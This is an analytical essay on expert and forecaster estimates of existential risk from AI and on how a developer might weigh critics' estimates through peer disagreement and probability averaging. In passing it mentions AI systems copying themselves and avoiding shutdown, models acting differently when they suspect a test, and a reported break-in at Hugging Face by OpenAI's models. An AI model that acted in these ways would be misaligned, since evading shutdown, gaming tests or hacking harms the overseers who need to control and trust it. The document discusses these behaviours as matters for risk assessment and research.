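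The next edition of the survey shows the same effect. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports that the median answer to the general question doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, up slightly from about 47% when the 2023 answers are pooled in the same way. The response rate was 10%, and 1,580 people remained in the analysis. Researchers at frontier developers are probably underrepresented, because their companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found people to survey.

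Respondents who saw a real chance of catastrophe were often optimists. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Respondents also disagreed about how fast AI should progress. When asked which pace would make them most hopeful, 35% chose a slower one and 39% a faster one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have shifted a lot, but the two questions differ too much to measure the change.

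### Complaints about the questions and the sample

Several researchers objected to the 2023 survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of the questions adopted a doomer's perspective, and that some required people to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. The second objection is fair for the question about long-run effects, but it doesn't explain the results as a whole, because the three direct questions didn't require that assumption and their medians were at least as high.

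Tim van Erven, of the University of Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and regretted it, because the questions invited speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen. His objection is hard to answer, because even the question about loss of control describes only a broad type of failure, and two people who both answer 5% may be imagining unrelated disasters. Grace accepts part of this criticism in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ*, conceding that nobody can tell how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction and how much to disempowerment, and that extinction's share may be low. Headlines about a "5% chance of extinction" therefore overstate what the respondents said.

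Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, pointed out that the survey left out the main AI ethics conferences, and she suspected that busy senior people would ignore the invitation. The first criticism is valid, but any shortage of senior people matters less because Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on estimates of extremely bad outcomes.

The larger worry is that researchers who feared AI were more likely to reply. Grace responds that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit when extinction came up. Grace also notes that only 10% of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The strongest evidence is that people who had given those effects little or very little thought gave the same median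 estimate, 5%, as everyone else. Some of the measurable bias ran the other way, since researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia replied less often than average and gave higher estimates of risk.

This makes it unlikely that AI safety enthusiasts produced the 5% median, but it can't rule out every difference between the 15% who replied and the 85% who didn't. Still, a company can't reasonably dismiss the concern as limited to a few eccentrics. About 1,200 respondents gave a probability of at least 10% on one of the three direct questions. Even if all of the roughly 17,000 people who didn't reply thought the risk was zero, those 1,200 would make up 6% of everyone AI Impacts contacted.

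Some critics also distrust the survey's funders, who include organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that gives AI risk high priority. Grace replies that money for such work has been easy to find, and that AI Impacts spent much of it on paying respondents to reduce bias. The questions and anonymised data are public, so developers can check the analysis.

Wording is the most serious problem. In a separate study, college graduates' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI fell by nearly six orders of magnitude when they first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Grace doubts that the same would happen with AI researchers. They have more mathematical training, and those who have thought most about the subject, and so have presumably met other small probabilities, give figures similar to or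 slightly higher than other researchers'. But AI Impacts' variations on the extinction question all asked for percentages, so the agreement between their results doesn't show whether the odds format would change researchers' estimates.

The researchers' other forecasts also give reason to treat their estimates with caution. In the 2023 survey, they gave machines a 50% chance of outdoing people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is little more than a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

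### Safety leaders and superforecasters

Groups hand-picked by organisers have given both higher and lower estimates. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey before a summit on the subject. Their median probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and their mean was 34%. Their median is five times the 2023 median for AI researchers, but the question covered every cause, including nuclear war. It also set a deadline, which should lower the estimates. The respondents disagreed about what disempowerment means, and one put the probability of extinction alone below 10%.

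The 25% figure mostly reflects the views of people who have made this danger their career. They know the arguments best, but few would have chosen the work if they thought the danger negligible, so the sample is skewed toward people who take it seriously.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that compared experts with superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions. It asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a population below 5,000. According to Grace and colleagues, the median was 3% among AI experts, 4.75% among experts on existential risk in general, and 0.38% among 88 superforecasters.

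The tournament's AI experts may have been at least as worried as the researchers in AI Impacts' larger survey. A world in which AI systems permanently rule a billion people counts as a catastrophe under AI Impacts' questions but as survival in the tournament. The tournament also had only about 30 AI experts, and the 95% confidence interval for their median estimate ran from 0.49% to 10%.

The eightfold gap between the AI experts and the superforecasters is harder to explain away, because both groups answered the same question. Neither the experts' greater knowledge of AI nor the superforecasters' record of accurate forecasts, which covers only periods short enough to check, settles a question about 2100.

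### Percentages that describe smaller disasters

Some of the high probabilities reported in 2026 are for harms much smaller than existential catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public answered questions between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. A single bad transport accident caused by AI could meet this threshold. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%, so superforecasters don't rate every AI risk lower than experts do.

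The panel also considered a catastrophe in which AI causes more than 10% of the world's population to die within five years. The experts put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best humans across mental and physical work. Such a catastrophe would kill more than 800 million people, but humanity would probably survive it, so these estimates are not forecasts of extinction.

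Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and revise their answers. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. The panel gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments carried on as usual. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design. With practical safeguards, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

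"Catastrophic" here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. These are very different events. Cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI already cost nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a one in four chance of these losses reaching $93 billion or more in 2031 if AI advances rapidly. Losses from such crime could therefore approach the financial threshold without any deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent and that small changes to them could move a risk across the 10% line.

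| Source | Who answered | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | Median 5% or 10% |
| Portfolio | AI researchers, 2024 | The same, general version | Median 10% |
| Pre-summit survey | 59 safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | Median 25% |
| Forecasting tournament | AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
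| Forecasting tournament | Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | Median 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts, 2025 | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar within five years | Mean 21.5% for the highest-rated risk |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Experts, 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 | Median 62% |

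The last four groups in the table took part in panels or a tournament, and the organisers chose whom to recruit, so a high response rate would not make such a group representative of AI experts in general.

In November 2026 Kauk put AI Impacts' general question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with 90% of the models between 3.5% and 15.8%. A developer shouldn't count these models as additional worried experts. They learned from text that includes the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to polls, experts, forecasters or the like, so their answers probably repeat existing opinion and add almost no evidence. Specialised AI forecasters are a more promising source. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but that researchers don't yet know how far this success extends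 to other kinds of question.

### Who predicted AI progress correctly?

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, but the same kinds of people have predicted how quickly AI would improve. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared such forecasts with 18 months of events. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

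Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%. Superforecasters also underestimated revenue, expecting OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised $90 billion by the end of 2026, a figure the companies passed by July.

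Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined 421 people's predictions about 2025. Most worked in AI, usually at a junior level, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that very advanced AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. This worried group predicted the results of technical tests well. It expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7%. It expected 62% on a test of computer hacking, and the best model reached 82%. It underestimated the annualised revenue of three leading companies, expecting $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

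The worried forecasters overestimated the public's reaction, though they did not exaggerate everything. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

These scores may be weaker evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. Progress in mathematics, programming and revenue has common causes, so a dozen forecasts that were all too low may reflect one mistake about how fast AI would progress. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by late 2026. They underestimated AI's capabilities more than the speed of its wider effects.

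### Does faster progress mean greater danger?

Superforecasters were too slow on AI progress, and they also gave the lowest estimates of extinction. Many people conclude that their estimates of danger must be too low as well. To test this, it helps to split the probability of a catastrophe into parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(rapid progress) × P(catastrophe, given rapid progress) + P(slow progress) × P(catastrophe, given slow progress).

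A forecaster who accepts the 2026 expert panel's figures of 10% for rapid progress and 2% for slow progress, and who initially gives rapid progress a 20% chance, would put the overall risk at 3.6% (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%). If two years of surprises lead the forecaster to raise the chance of rapid progress to 80%, the estimate rises to 8.4%. Further surprises about speed cannot raise it above 10%. A second forecaster who thinks even very capable AI would be easy to control, and who puts the risk at 0.1% in both cases, has no reason to change the estimate.

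A poor record of predicting progress is therefore evidence against the first part of a forecast and much weaker evidence against the rest. The experts on the panel wrote that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. Some of them still thought a catastrophe on that scale was unlikely because smaller disasters would force governments to act first. Predictions about public alarm in 2025 did poorly, which should make a developer less sure that governments would act in time.

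The link between capability and danger is clearest where experts described it in advance. In a study of biological risk by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain capabilities. If those capabilities arrive early, experts who gave such forecasts have reason, by their own account, to raise their estimates. Events moved in that direction in 2025, when OpenAI raised its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high. The forecasters whom Epoch AI studied had given that only a 30% chance. This evidence concerns epidemics that people cause with AI's help, however, and is little evidence about whether AI systems would seize control for themselves.

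Experts' forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive are only loosely related to their estimates of its danger. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, AI researchers' expected date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, yet their mean probability of extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9% and the median stayed at 5%. Among the 59 safety leaders, those who expected advanced AI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences over timing account for about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates.

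The company leaders' better forecasting record is a reason to take Amodei seriously about how soon very capable systems will arrive. It doesn't confirm Amodei's estimate of the chance that those systems will destroy humanity, or support another executive's confidence that they won't.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They considered three ways to justify such an estimate. An insurer can count past accidents, but there are no past cases of AI causing extinction, and the extinctions of other animals are too different to be a guide. An astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from well-tested physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of advanced AI. That leaves personal judgement, and there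 is no way to check whether anyone's judgement about such an event is good.

They also doubted that a strong forecasting record would help, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes errors about rare events. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between a forecast and what happened, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If the true risk is 0.38%, a forecast of 3% worsens the score by an average of (0.03 − 0.0038)², or about 0.0007 points. Saying 60% when the true chance is 50% worsens it by 0.01, about fifteen times as much. A forecaster could exaggerate every small risk eightfold, or dismiss small risks, and still have an excellent record.

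The surveys give this argument plenty of support. Changing the format of a question moved the public's answers by a factor of nearly a million. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of the researchers surveyed in December 2024 put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. Dietterich adds that most respondents are not doing a careful risk analysis, and he would rather see money go to research that does.

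Grace replies in the AI Impacts *FAQ* that people can't avoid guessing. A government that lets a technology proceed quickly is guessing at its harms and benefits just as much as one that restricts it. If no estimate is good enough to act on, that includes the estimate that the risk is zero or low enough to ignore. Grace agrees that the numbers are rough and would prefer a trustworthy model, but thinks the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever has to decide.

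This is a good answer to anyone who treats uncertainty as safety, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't do that. They favour policies, such as measures that make society more resilient, that would be worthwhile across a wide range of risk estimates, including very low ones. Their advice works well when such policies exist. It helps a frontier developer less in deciding whether to train a much more capable model, because training it is attractive if the risk is one in a million and reckless if it is one in ten. Even if the developer refuses to write down a probability, its choice will reveal roughly how large it believes the risk is.

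Precision may matter less than the critics and defenders suppose. A reader of Hanania's essay commented that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for much the same policy of trying to make the risk far smaller. That seems right for research on safeguards, but less obviously right for steps with large downsides, such as a long halt. The argument also wouldn't extend to an estimate of one in 15 million.

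### What a developer can take from the numbers

The surveys justify a company in treating existential risk as a serious professional concern, whatever its own leaders think. But they are too imprecise to support a plan that makes sense at 10% and fails at 3%, since different wording or a different group of experts could easily produce either figure. If a decision depends on that difference, the company needs better evidence than another survey would provide.

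A developer should also be careful about taking comfort from low estimates. Another commenter on Hanania's essay observed that some optimistic forecasters may expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. Their estimates would then be low because the forecasters assumed precautions, and a company couldn't use those estimates to justify dropping the precautions. The Delphi study avoids this problem because its questions cover futures with and without safeguards.

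Most importantly, these questions were about AI as a whole, not a particular company, and they often covered a century or had no time limit. A frontier developer needs to know how much its next model would add to the risk, compared with waiting or building it differently. That could be far less than 5%, because most of the risk may come from later systems or competitors. It could also be a large share of the total if the company leads the field and its model speeds up everyone else.

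The company can ask its own staff that question. The survey results are a reason to ask some for percentages and others for odds, to see how much the answers depend on the format. The company could also ask for predictions that can be checked within months, such as whether the next model will escape a test environment or whether outside testers will defeat a given safeguard. It will then know which employees have been too calm and which too alarmed before it has to decide about the model after that.

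## How far a developer should move towards its critics

A developer that has collected its own staff's estimates will still face critics with much higher ones. Suppose its leaders put the chance of an existential catastrophe from the company's work at 1%, while a well-qualified critic who has read the same arguments puts it at 20%. The leaders could keep their own figure, adopt the critic's or choose one in between. Philosophers have argued for about two decades over which of these is reasonable.

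### Peers who disagree

Two people are epistemic peers on a question if they know the evidence equally well and are equally good at judging it. Before they compare answers, there is no reason to think either is more likely to be right.

The philosopher David Christensen imagines two friends, equally good at mental arithmetic, who work out each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely, a response philosophers call conciliation. Adam Elga, who also defends conciliation, asks what would happen if one friend always sided with herself. After a hundred such bills, she would conclude that she was better at arithmetic, although she had checked nothing and had learned only that the two of them disagreed.

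Christensen adds an independence requirement, which says that people deciding how far to trust someone must set aside the reasoning behind their own answer. Otherwise the friend who got $43 could say that the other must have made a mistake, since the answer is $43. Likewise, a developer can't call a critic unreliable just for believing the risk is 20%. It needs grounds that would make sense to somebody with no opinion about the risk, such as the interests and track records on Goldman's list.

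Thomas Kelly objects that conciliation ignores how well each person reasoned. If the evidence supports 20% and the developer's leaders have misread it, meeting in the middle makes the critic abandon a correct conclusion and gives the leaders' mistake as much weight as the critic's good reasoning. Kelly thinks people should consider the original evidence as well as the disagreement, so whoever reasoned better should move less. He accepts that when many independent peers agree, their opinions can outweigh one person's reading of the evidence.

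Kelly is probably right about what an ideal reasoner would do. But a developer that has reasoned badly usually doesn't know it, and will feel as entitled to stand firm as one that has reasoned well. Kelly's view is more useful as a reason to go back to the arguments. The developer's leaders could ask which step brings their estimate down to 1%, and have somebody who didn't work on the estimate check that step.

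Most defenders of conciliation also accept an exception for absurd answers. If one friend says that each share is $450, more than the whole bill, the other can ignore that answer because a quick check shows it is absurd. The exception doesn't fit a 20% estimate of the risk, because a developer has no comparable check and many informed people give estimates in that range. It better fits an executive who says the risk is exactly zero.

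### Averaging 1% and 20%

A developer that accepts conciliation still has to find the middle, and different methods put it in different places. The plain average of 1% and 20% is 10.5%. The main alternative is to average the odds. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The geometric mean of two odds is the square root of their product:

√(1/99 × 1/4) = √(1/396) ≈ 1/19.9

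Odds of 1 to 19.9 are a probability of about 4.8%, less than half the plain average.

The developer might also trust itself more than the critic. If it gives the critic a tenth of the weight, the weighted average of the two probabilities is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. The weighted geometric mean of the odds is (1/99)^0.9 × (1/4)^0.1, or about 1/72, which is a probability of 1.4%.

| Developer | Critic | Weight on critic | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
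|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | Half | 10.5% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 20% | A tenth | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| 0.01% | 20% | Half | 10.0% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 50% | Half | 40.0% | 39.6% |

The plain average makes sense when one side has roughly the right picture of the world and nobody knows which. If the leaders think there is a 50% chance that the critic understands AI correctly, in which case the risk is 20%, and a 50% chance that they themselves do, in which case it is 1%, then the rules of probability give a risk of 10.5%.

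The geometric mean makes more sense when both people understand the problem in the same way and their estimates scatter around the right answer, so that odds ten times too high are about as likely as odds ten times too low. It also gives the same result whether they average before or after taking new evidence into account. Suppose both people learn something that they agree is three times as likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. The geometric mean gives 13.1% in either order. The plain average gives 26.0% if they average first and 22.9% if they update first, and it is hard to see why the order should matter.

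As the table shows, the choice matters a lot for small probabilities but barely for ones like 30% and 50%. When the developer's estimate falls from 1% to 0.01%, the plain average hardly changes, because the critic's much higher figure makes up most of it. The geometric mean falls to about a tenth of its previous value, and a single estimate of zero would make it zero. The geometric mean therefore gives very low estimates a worrying amount of influence, since few people can explain why they chose 0.01% over 1%.

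For existential risk, the plain average is usually the better starting point, because the two sides tend to have different pictures of how AI works. One very alarmed person can raise that average a lot, so the developer should choose the weights carefully. But even a small weight matters, because the developer in the example could keep its estimate below 2% only if it gave the critic's picture less than about a 5% chance of being right. The developer should also choose its method before it sees the numbers, or it could halve its risk estimate by switching methods, without learning anything new about the risk.

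Sometimes no average of a developer's estimate and its critics' estimates is right. Suppose two people both start at 5%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 10%. Each piece roughly doubles the odds, so anyone who has both should be at about 19%, but any average of the two estimates is 10%. A developer therefore has to ask critics why they hold their estimates.

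A single probability also doesn't show how much of it reflects ignorance. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. One face has a star, two don't, and nobody has seen the other three. A reasonable answer to how confident to be in rolling a star might be 1/6, which counts only the known star, while the answer to whether a star could come up might be 4/6, which includes the three unseen faces. CSET calls these measures belief and plausibility and recommends them for AI risk, where ignorance matters more than chance. If a developer puts the risk at 1% and a critic puts it at 20%, the developer may be describing what the evidence has established and the critic what it hasn't ruled out. They would then disagree less than their numbers suggest, though they would still need to decide which question matters for the company.

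### Is the developer its critic's peer?

Giving the two sides equal weight assumes that they are equally likely to be right. Developers can reasonably object that they know more, because they have seen their own models' test results, failures and safeguards, and outside critics mostly haven't.

This argument would be stronger if the evidence reassured the people who had seen it. When Coxon left Anthropic with a warning, Hubinger replied that Coxon was "correct", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). A company can't explain this disagreement by saying that its critics lack access. International Business Times reports that Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, thought many people there had not taken in how much was at stake, whereas people at Anthropic had. So staff with similar access to models can have quite different levels of concern.

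Private evidence also has to bear on the disputed point. Results from today's models can show whether a safeguard works now, but they are much weaker evidence of whether people could correct a future system far more capable than they are, which is often what the critic doubts. A good test is to show the evidence in confidence to a few critics who understand it. If they lower their estimates of the risk, the private evidence did give the developer an advantage in judging it.

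On the other hand, the developer is judging its own case, since its income and its leaders' life's work depend on the risk being low enough to continue. This consideration meets the independence requirement better than most, because both sides can agree that the developer has money at stake without agreeing about the danger.

Elga concedes that in a dispute like the one over abortion, the two sides disagree about so many connected questions that, once they set these aside, neither has much basis left for judging the other a peer. This gives developers a way to avoid conciliation, because people who disagree about extinction from AI often also disagree about whether machines can have goals, how quickly AI will improve and whether long theoretical arguments are any use. A developer could say that its critics are wrong about all of these too. But the critics can say the same about the developer,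 and if neither side counts as the other's peer, it doesn't follow that the developer is the better judge.

Not everyone with an opinion is a peer. *Big bang, low bar* criticises the journal Nature for an editorial that dismissed concerns about AI as "fearmongering narratives", although the journal's editors had no expertise comparable to that of Russell and the other scientists who had raised them. A developer shouldn't discount the judgement of a qualified critic or sceptic because of confident outsiders, whether they are dismissive or alarmed.

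Competition is another reason for a developer to doubt its own risk estimate. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* deals with cases where several parties can each act alone. If their estimates scatter around the truth, the one who acts is likely to be the one who most underestimates the danger. Similarly, the winner of an auction has often overvalued the item, so sensible bidders bid less. For the same reason, a company that is going ahead because it thinks the risk is unusually low should raise its estimate, even before hearing from critics. This applies less to a company like Anthropic, whose chief executive gives a high estimate and goes ahead for other reasons.

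It is hard to derive a precise weight from all this, but one tenth looks too low for a well-informed critic unless the developer can point to specific evidence on the disputed point that the critic lacks.

### Hinton's two estimates

Hinton has publicly done roughly what Christensen and Elga recommend. In June 2024, in a question-and-answer session with METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, he said his own estimate of the existential threat was above 50%, but he didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower. His estimate after taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew was "sort of 10 to 20%".

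The weight this gives other people depends on the averaging method. Suppose, for illustration, that Hinton's own estimate was 50%, everyone else's came to 1%, and he ended at 15%. With a plain average, he would have given his own estimate about 29% of the weight, which is modest for a Nobel laureate talking about his own field. With the geometric mean of the odds, he would have given it about 62%.

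Hinton's adjustment can mislead a developer that wants to learn from him. If the developer averaged its own 1% with his 15%, it would get 8%, but the 15% already takes sceptics' opinions into account, so the developer would be counting them twice. His unadjusted 50% is the better input, and it gives 25.5%. Developers should ask both critics and sceptics for the estimates they would give if they ignored everyone else's opinion, and then average the answers.

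Still, 50% isn't a fair summary of what Hinton believes. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes only his statement that the risk is more than 50%. It leaves out his adjustment, so readers will think he is more alarmed, all things considered, than he said he was.

By autumn 2026 Hinton was using the lower figure more loosely. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had complained that it wasn't based on science or research. According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋：AI灭绝人类的概率，是10%到20%* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, Hinton answered that he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen. He compared it to a car with a 10% chance of overturning, which nobody would get into. In news.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton*, he placed himself among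 the reasonable people between those who put the risk at zero and those who put it at 99%.

Huang has a point, because a number chosen to convey seriousness doesn't belong in a careful average. An estimate also gains no support from falling between two extremes, since anyone can shift the middle by taking a more extreme position. But NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that Hinton also told the BBC it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1%. The developer in the example has made that assumption, and it can ask for Hinton's reasons even if it ignores his percentages.

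### Eight weeks of argument

An adversarial collaboration brings together people who disagree and has them work out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in March 2024, reports on one that ran in April and May 2023. Researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts in the field who were concerned about the risk. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other people in effective altruism had recommended the concerned group.

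Participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Meeting in the middle would have put both groups at 12.6% by the plain average or 1.8% by the geometric mean. Neither came close, and many participants said the discussions hadn't caused the changes they did make.

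Misunderstanding doesn't explain this, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Stubbornness may explain some of it. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether anyone had changed their mind. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann suggests another explanation. He proved that two rational people can't keep disagreeing if they start from the same prior probabilities and each knows what the other now believes and that both are rational. When people do keep disagreeing, at least one of these conditions must not hold. *The Unilateralist's Curse* notes that the assumption of identical priors is especially doubtful.

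The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. They also trusted theoretical arguments with many steps more than the sceptics did. A reader who commented on the published summary suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a longer argument than someone who expects more of the same. Another reader replied that this probably explains why the argument is long, but that long arguments about the future are usually wrong. That reader also thought the sceptics' refusal to change their minds counted heavily against the concerned group, because superforecasters had little to lose by doing so.

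The groups agreed about much of the distant future. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, compared with 2045 for the median concerned participant. Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing. This gives a developer limited reassurance, because the sceptics also saw a serious long-term risk.

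The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's conclusion, and wanted ones that would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. A positive finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted real demonstrations, and a negative one would reassure the concerned group. But the Forecasting Research Institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

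Other cruxes mattered mainly to one side. The concerned group cared most about progress in alignment, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability, which take up much of the public argument, were poor cruxes.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models resembles the demonstrations that the sceptics had asked for. It doesn't settle the crux, because hacking into a company's servers is not the same as self-copying or resisting shutdown. But asking the same 22 people for new estimates would take little effort, and would show whether the sceptics respond to evidence as they said they would.

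### Disagreements that evidence could settle

A larger and more recent analysis, *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), sorts disagreements by type. It used several language models to extract the arguments about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and 2026. On existential risk, it compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones, and 82% of the 9,182 pairs contradicted each other. In the debate about AI and human relationships only 26% did, so people there were often arguing about different things.

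For each contradictory pair, the models looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled all their other disagreements. On average, 40.1% of root disagreements were about causes, such as whether training gives an AI system a drive to preserve itself. Another 25.7% were about forecasts, 19.0% were about present facts, and 11.1% were about values. The rest were about definitions.

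LeCun and Yampolskiy, one of the pairs, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about whether capabilities will arrive slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable. LeCun points out that countermeasures have always followed new technologies, and Yampolskiy answers that after an extinction nobody would be left to develop one.

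These percentages deserve some caution because podcast guests are not a representative sample and language models did the sorting. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they checked only the extraction, not the classification into roots. Still, the result fits the adversarial collaboration, where the disagreement also came mostly from forecasts and ideas about causes.

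Koçak and colleagues conclude that time can settle forecasts and research can narrow disagreements about causes. The second conclusion is too optimistic about some of the most important causes. A developer can test whether its alignment methods still work on each larger model, whether models behave differently when they suspect a test, and whether containment holds. It can agree with a critic beforehand on which results would change each side's view, and by how much. But no safe experiment can show whether people would recover from losing control of a superintelligence. Evidence from weaker systems helps only if both sides accept that stronger systems will resemble them, and many people don't.

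Such disagreements often come from broader differences about the future. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) distinguish three views in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. The extinction doctrine is that people will probably lose control of superintelligence. The dominance doctrine is that whoever builds it first will control it and gain overwhelming power over everyone else. The replacement doctrine is that AI will take over much human work without ending civilisation or giving anyone that kind of power.

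A warning means different things under each doctrine. Someone who believes in dominance may agree with the critic that AI will soon be extremely powerful, and conclude that the company should hurry so that a hostile state doesn't build it first. They disagree mainly about whether the builders could keep control. Someone who believes in replacement would first need persuading that AI could become so powerful. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts hedge between doctrines. Amodei seems to be an example. They quote his essays on the need for democracies to stay ahead of China as statements of the dominance doctrine, yet he also puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%.

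Some disagreements about danger are really about what other people will do. If Anyone Builds It objects to single estimates because one person may give a high figure believing that the world can't prevent a catastrophe, and another believing that it can but won't. For instance, a critic might reach 20% by putting the risk at 30% if the companies keep racing and 5% if they coordinate, with a 60% chance that they keep racing. A developer that asks for the separate figures may find that it agrees with the critic about the 5%, and that its own 1% estimate depended on a degree of coordination that the developer is doing nothing to bring about.

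Only a small share of the disagreements on the podcast were about values, probably because the guests were mostly discussing how large the risk was. Values matter more in disagreements between a company and its critics. Two people who both put the risk at 5% can still disagree about whether faster medical progress would justify it, and about whether a private company may take it on behalf of people who never agreed to it. Further tests of the company's models won't settle either question.

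## How earlier warnings about technologies were handled

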